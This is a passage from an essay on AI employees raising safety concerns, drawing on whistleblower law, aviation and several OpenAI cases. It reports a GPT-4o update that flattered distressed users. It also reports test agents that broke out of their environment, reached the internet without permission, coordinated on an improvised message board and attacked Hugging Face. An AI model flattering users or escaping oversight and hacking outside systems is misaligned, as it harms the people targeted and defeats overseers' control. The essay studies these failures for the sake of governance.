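The law that protects most US federal employees covers five kinds of disclosure, according to MSPB:

- a breach of a law or regulation
- serious mismanagement
- serious waste of public money
- misuse of official power
- a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

The first four require somebody to have broken a rule, managed badly or misused money or power. The fifth can apply when nobody has done anything wrong. If the nurse worked at a veterans' hospital, it could protect her even if the manufacturer and the hospital had followed every rule. The test is whether a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could reasonably reach her conclusion, so she wouldn't have to prove that the pump was faulty.

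A law that protected only reports of violations would not protect someone who reports a hazard that breaks no rule. That gap is widest in new industries with few safety rules, including AI.

Even under the federal law, a danger has to meet a higher standard than a violation. A danger that breaks no rule has to be substantial and specific, while MSPB points out that a violation can qualify even if it is unlikely to cause death or serious injury. An employee with a vague but justified worry about the pump may therefore have less protection than one who reports a missing signature on its maintenance log. If an employer had a rule requiring staff to stop using any pump with unexplained readings, the nurse could report a breach of that rule without having to establish the danger.

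Protection can also depend on whom the employee tells. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that telling a wrongdoer about his own misconduct was not a protected disclosure, because it revealed nothing hidden. That reasoning makes some sense for fraud, since a clerk who finds false bills gains little by confronting the person behind them. But it left unprotected the most direct kind of safety challenge, such as a nurse telling a doctor that what he is doing is wrong. Congress reversed the rule in 2012.

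In another case, a doctor gave patients' records to members of Congress and to people outside the government to show what he saw as poor treatment of veterans. The Merit Systems Protection Board held that the law protected the disclosure to Congress but not the others. His concern was the same each time, so its seriousness didn't determine whether the law protected him.

The law also does little about colleagues' disapproval, whichever kind of problem someone reports. It bans retaliation through personnel actions, such as a demotion or a poor appraisal, but not all unpleasant treatment. Of the roughly 400 people in the 2010 survey who said they had faced reprisals or threats for reporting something, 64 percent said coworkers or managers had shunned them and 9 percent said they had lost their jobs. The 9 percent figure is probably too low, because most people who had lost a federal job would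 not have been there to take the survey.

### Which differences have evidence behind them

The law treats safety concerns and fraud reports differently. US law provides payments to people who expose fraud against the government, while aviation rules protect pilots who report their own mistakes. A law that covers reports of violations may not cover reports of danger.

The evidence for differences in behavior is much weaker. People in the Australian survey reported safety problems about as often as theft and false claims, and the military survey put safety problems and stealing in the same group. The finding that ordinary employees report hazards more readily than theft is suggestive, but it needs a study designed to test it. Believing that reporting will achieve nothing seems to keep people silent about both hazards and theft.

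The contrasts in timing, proof and hindsight rest mostly on argument. The Challenger and Columbia accidents show that these differences can matter, but two accidents can't show how much they affect most employees. Researchers could test this by presenting the same people with a hazard and a billing fraud, with equally strong evidence and equally serious consequences, and recording what they say about each. Some of the hazards would need to be nobody's fault, because surveys of wrongdoing miss those.

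## Safety concerns inside AI companies

It can be legal for an AI company to release a model that its own staff think is dangerous. Employees who object are therefore often more like a nurse who suspects that a pump is faulty than a clerk who has found false bills. They may have only a few odd results as evidence, and the harm they fear may never happen.

Outsiders know about these objections largely from journalists, former employees and the companies' own accounts of things that went wrong. Like the inquiries into Challenger and Chester, this evidence can show where a particular warning stopped, but not how often managers act on warnings. Many of the public cases also involve OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI may listen to warnings less well than its competitors, but reporters may also watch it more closely, and it has published detailed accounts of two of its own failures.

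Some concerns only loosely fit the definition of safety voice, which is about preventing physical harm. An employee may worry that a chatbot flatters people who are in distress, or that a foreign government could steal a model. Either could lead to injuries, but only after several further steps, so colleagues can more easily disagree about how serious the problem is.

### A model that felt slightly off

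In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model in what they call a "vibe check". Some of them said the updated model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

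OpenAI considered withholding the update based only on the testers' impressions, but decided not to. It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The testers mentioned that something seemed off, but they hadn't identified the problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and no hands-on tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. A more specific warning would have been harder to outweigh. If a tester had reported that the model encouraged a user's plan to quit his job that night (an invented example), managers could have tried the same conversation themselves.

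OpenAI's managers heard the testers' concerns but gave more weight to favorable results from a user test. The test was a poor check for flattery, because people who enjoy flattery may rate a flattering model highly. The fault that the testers sensed may therefore have partly produced the favorable results. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it thinks this helped cause the problem.

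The testers were in a position like that of Boisjoly, who knew that cold was "away from goodness" but couldn't quantify the risk. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such impressions, even when user tests look good. That moves some of the burden of proof onto those who want to launch. But the company can waive its own rule, as NASA waived its constraint on shuttle launches for six flights in a row.

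The account also leaves out how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they feel that way about most updates, the managers' decision looks more reasonable than it does in hindsight.

### The user OpenAI did not report

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described gun violence over several days and passed the posts to staff. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. According to The Standard, citing The Wall Street Journal, some of them thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

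Eight months later, on February 10, 2026, the user killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Software detected the danger, so the case depends on how people responded. According to The Standard, some employees recognized the danger and warned their leaders, who rejected the warning. The Decoder also says that management made the decision. But Fortune (2026), citing the same newspaper, reports that the group of employees debated the matter and decided not to call the police. If Fortune's account is right, the staff misjudged the danger, and better listening by executives would not have helped.

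OpenAI replied that the posts had not met its threshold for telling the police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". It keeps the threshold high because reporting more people could cause unintended harm. This is a serious argument, because if one in 500 such users went on to attack someone, reporting all 500 would send the police to 499 people who would not have attacked anyone.

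The threshold also put the burden of proof on employees who wanted to act. Fixed limits on an airliner's approach help a first officer who wants to abandon the landing, but under OpenAI's rule, employees would have had to show from a chat log that an attack was about to happen. The attack was eight months away, so the leaders may have applied their rule correctly and still made the wrong decision.

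OpenAI later changed its position, and a company representative said it would now refer the same account to the police, according to a press report reposted on a forum, *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. As the title indicates, the ban had not kept the shooter from using ChatGPT through another account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. Nobody knows whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting.

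### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.) People at OpenAI had several chances to act beforehand:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Months before | Two employees emailed executives that staff were not monitoring tests of the newest models properly |
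| May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 8 | The main part of the attack began |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |

The emails come from a New York Times report, reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told the two employees that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would be released on time. The employees said no extra safeguards followed. They had noticed a hazard, judged it worth raising and reported it in writing to people with the power to act. This is the clearest case here of a warning that failed at the last step, getting those people to act on it.

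OpenAI disputes that it ignores safety concerns. Its spokesperson said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the Times report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. The spokesperson added that the company needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's own technical report, which is the source for the later signals. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised the alarm, so nobody had to find the courage to contradict a superior. The on-call staff traced the alarm to agents using the message board and decided that the test could go on. They misjudged the danger, and making it safer to speak up would not have changed that. A rule that unauthorized internet access ends a test might have led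 them to stop, and the team in May could have cited the same rule.

The step that failed in May is harder to identify. Either the team missed the significance of what it saw, or it kept quiet, or it told someone who could have stopped the tests and that person failed to act. OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which fits any of these possibilities.

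According to Fortune (2026), the attack peaked on July 11–13, two weeks after the alert. Halting the test on June 27 would have delayed OpenAI somewhat, but by late August the company had paused some work on its models and postponed its next release anyway, which set back the schedule that the executives had been protecting.

### Taking a concern outside

OpenAI employees began warning the company's leaders and board before late 2022 that outsiders could easily obtain secrets about its technology, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees left these conversations believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left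 in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems. One of AsiaOne's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. The employees may have eventually helped persuade managers to do this, but the Hugging Face attack a month earlier probably had more influence.

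People whose companies don't listen to their concerns sometimes go to a regulator or the press. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports such people, found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, choosing those about AI safety or the leading AI companies. Six of the 22 name the whistleblower. In four of those six, the whistleblower first raised the concern internally, at Google (two cases), Microsoft and Tesla.

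AIWI's cases are weak evidence that insiders usually try internal channels first, though they are consistent with what researchers have found in other industries. They provide no evidence about how well those channels work, because if a manager promptly fixed a problem that an engineer raised, AIWI would have no whistleblower case to collect. AIWI also worked from public information and asked the whistleblowers, but not the companies, to check its accounts.

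The consequences for people who raised concerns varied. Shane Jones, who warned about violent images from Microsoft's image generator, still works at the company. Two former OpenAI employees who signed a public letter about AI risks in 2024 now work at Anthropic. An AI worker who loses a job over a safety concern may therefore be able to move to a competitor, unlike a nurse in a town with one hospital.

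Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They claim the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says they had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links the three to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

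Both explanations could be partly true. The public record doesn't settle the matter, and the fired employees' former colleagues can't easily settle it either. Milliken and colleagues found that people often learn to keep quiet by watching what happens to others, so the firings could raise C, the personal harm from speaking up in the earlier inequality, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) draws the broader lesson that self-policing is dangerous. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he hears mostly from people whose employers disappointed them.

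### Company policies

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. More than 500 people may have signed. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes how Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, refused. His shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and news outlets put their value at $1.7 to $2 million. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard agreements.

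Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about AI risks, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up anonymous ways of raising concerns and to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements.

OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January. It covers AI safety as well as breaches of law and company policy, bans retaliation, and confirms that employees may report concerns to government agencies. Employees can also use an anonymous Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024. They may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

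OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some cases go to a board committee. Those teams are suited to deciding whether somebody broke a rule, but a concern that a model flatters vulnerable people needs a judgment from someone who understands models and can delay a release. AIWI mainly criticizes OpenAI's policy for not clearly separating the people who handle reports from executives, lawyers and human resources. It also doubts that the ban on retaliation legally binds the company.

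As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. The AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, rated how clearly companies allow safety whistleblowing despite confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7 each, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got 0. The scores measure what companies promise in public, not how they respond to reports.

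### Dangers that break no law

The main protection for AI employees in California, where most of the leading American companies are based, is a general law in the state's labor code. It bars employers from retaliating against people who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though safety tests show that users can trick it into giving extremely effective help with making a biological weapon. If no rule forbids the release, the law does not protect an employee who tells the government about it.

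The Hugging Face case shows a similar problem with timing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a lawsuit alleges the attack broke a California law on computer access. An employee who reported the attack could have pointed to that law. The two employees who complained about poor monitoring months earlier, when their warning could have done the most good, had no obvious violation to cite.

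California narrowed the gap in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. It protects some employees who report an extreme danger, even if the company has broken no rule. The version of the bill that the Institute for Law & AI analyzed required a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage, in one of four ways, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. The final law lowered the number of people to 50, but it covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing such risks. Reports about the sycophantic update or a user like the one in Tumbler Ridge would not easily qualify.

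Other workers have broader protection. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, note that American railroad employees are protected when they report a hazardous condition in good faith, and that Illinois protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. They also warn against a compromise that would protect reports of danger only when the company has violated its own policies, because companies could then reduce their exposure by writing weaker policies.

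Trade secret law leaves a second gap. Under federal law, an employee may reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That protection doesn't cover an employee who wants to report a release that is dangerous but legal, and the employee may not be able to explain the danger without revealing the secret.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees across the United States who report AI risks in good faith, make restrictive confidentiality agreements unenforceable and let people take their cases to court instead of private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still before Congress in early 2026. By late September, according to Duball, Congress was at an impasse over AI and President Trump opposed federal legislation. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower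 rules to people who report breaches of the act, so it protects reports of violations more clearly than reports of danger.

Protection from retaliation doesn't ensure that anyone reads a report. Bullock and Arnold want a government office that can receive sensitive disclosures securely and act on them quickly. In the inequality, anti-retaliation laws lower C, while such an office could raise e, the chance that speaking changes the outcome.

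### The new safety teams and auditors

In September 2026 six companies signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December. By December 31 each should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards, and each aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

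None of these commitments mentions staff concerns. An auditor who only examines documents and test results could miss what the two OpenAI employees knew, because their complaint was about how people were running the tests. The companies could fix this cheaply by letting auditors interview staff in private and see every concern raised in the past year and what managers did about it.

Authority matters as much as access. Before the Columbia accident, the staff of NASA's safety office lacked independent authority and asked few questions, and the new teams could end up the same way. The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, and the auditors have no set deadline.

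### Which findings carry over

Airlines and hospitals differ from AI companies in several ways that affect whether their methods would work there:

| Condition | Airline crews | Hospital staff | AI company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Fixed limits for many maneuvers | Guidelines for many procedures | Few, and companies largely set their own |
| Frequent feedback | Every landing | Many patients a day | Fast for a chatbot's manner, very little for rare disasters |
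| Independent investigator | The NTSB | Regulators and public inquiries | Often the company itself |
| Shared personal danger | The captain is on the plane | The surgeon is not at risk | Executives face little more risk than the public |
| Licensed profession | Yes | Yes, for doctors and nurses | No |

Scripts such as CUS depend most on agreed standards. When a trainee says that the oxygen level is 74 percent and four attempts at intubation have failed, the doctor knows what both facts mean. The GPT-4o testers had no such standard, and speaking more firmly would not have helped them identify what was wrong with the model. The script's last resort, going up the chain of command, wouldn't have helped the two employees who emailed executives, because their emails had already gone nearly to the top. Scripts fit better when staff are watching a test as it runs and someone has minutes to decide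 whether to stop it, though even then a fixed stopping rule would probably help more.

The finding about encouragement from leaders should transfer more easily, because it doesn't depend on an industry having standards or licenses. But the surgeon who encouraged students to question him could act on a question immediately, while a team leader who encourages questions at an AI company may have no power to delay a release. If the executive who controls the schedule turns down every request for more time, employees whose team leaders encourage them to speak up may only learn that it is pointless.

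Captains have a strong reason to listen to warnings because they share the danger, while AI executives mostly don't share it. Surgeons also act on warnings that concern only the patient, so shared danger isn't essential, and United 173 showed that it isn't sufficient. But without it, the company loses by stopping, while others suffer most of the harm if it continues.

Putting the burden of proof on those who want to proceed worked for ordinary shuttle launches because contractors had to meet agreed requirements. AI companies would first have to decide what counts as enough proof. A company that wanted to be 95 percent confident that a model does something dangerous in fewer than one conversation in a million would need about three million test conversations without a failure, and the result would hold only if the tests resembled real use. Demanding certainty would block every release, so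 someone has to choose a lower standard before the release date is close.

AI companies have an advantage over NASA because they can withdraw a product after launch. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update in about a day, so a cautious, partial release is a reasonable way to gather evidence. This doesn't work for harm that nobody can undo, or for harm that happens before release, as at Hugging Face, where the agents were still in testing. A company should therefore ask for proof of safety before it gives a powerful model a test that involves hacking, not only at launch.

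A formal dissent procedure like NASA's would have given the two OpenAI employees a written decision and a right of appeal. The appeal is the important part, because they had already received a reply by email. At NASA, an appeal can reach engineers whose funding doesn't come from the program they are judging. In an AI company, an appeal against a top executive's decision can go only to the chief executive or the board, and employees had already taken their security worries to OpenAI's board. Internal dissent therefore needs a final reviewer who doesn't depend on the release, such as the outside auditor or a government office.

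NASA's confidential reporting system relies on an independent recipient and on pilots' wish to protect their licenses. OpenAI's Integrity Line belongs to the employer, and AI researchers have no license to protect. Anonymity is also weaker, because if only eight people know how a test is going, managers who receive an anonymous complaint about it have eight suspects. AIWI's cases include a report that OpenAI built a tool to trace which employees had access to leaked information. A company may have good reasons to trace leaks, but staff who know about the tool may not believe that a hotline is anonymous.

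### For and against copying aviation

The best argument for borrowing from aviation is that companies could learn from one another's near misses. In 1974 a TWA plane crashed on an approach that United had warned only its own pilots about. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A confidential, industry-wide system for reporting near misses might have alerted all the companies earlier. NASA's system shows that competitors can contribute to such a system without naming the people involved.

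Aviation also started from a weak position, because pilots distrusted their regulator and mocked the first crew resource management (CRM) courses. Airlines adopted the training without proof that it prevented accidents, because it cost little compared with a crash. An AI company could reasonably adopt stopping rules, private interviews with auditors and a written answer to every serious concern for the same reason, without waiting for proof that they work.

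However, AI companies would be copying a method whose main benefit is still unproven even in aviation. Hospitals, which have much more in common with cockpits than AI companies do, have already adopted it with mixed results.

Aviation's lessons also last because aircraft change slowly. Pilots can fly the same type for decades, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. What staff learn from one model's near miss may not apply to the next. A regulator can ground one type of aircraft at every airline at once, but an AI company that delays a release on its own may fall behind its competitors, and its managers know this when they hear a warning.

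The most serious of these objections seems to be that companies may copy only the visible parts of other industries' systems. A company can set up a hotline in a few weeks and compare it to NASA's reporting system, even though the hotline lacks the independent recipient that made pilots willing to report. The stopping rules and outside investigators are harder to copy because they take decisions away from executives.

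Companies could test whether staff speak up and managers listen by planting a known fault in a model shortly before a mock launch. They could record who notices the fault, who mentions it and whether the person in charge stops the launch. The NTSB suggested a similar exercise for pilots, using deliberate errors in the simulator. Because the managers wouldn't know about the fault, the exercise would measure whether they actually listen. The hospital simulations couldn't measure this because the senior staff in them followed a script.
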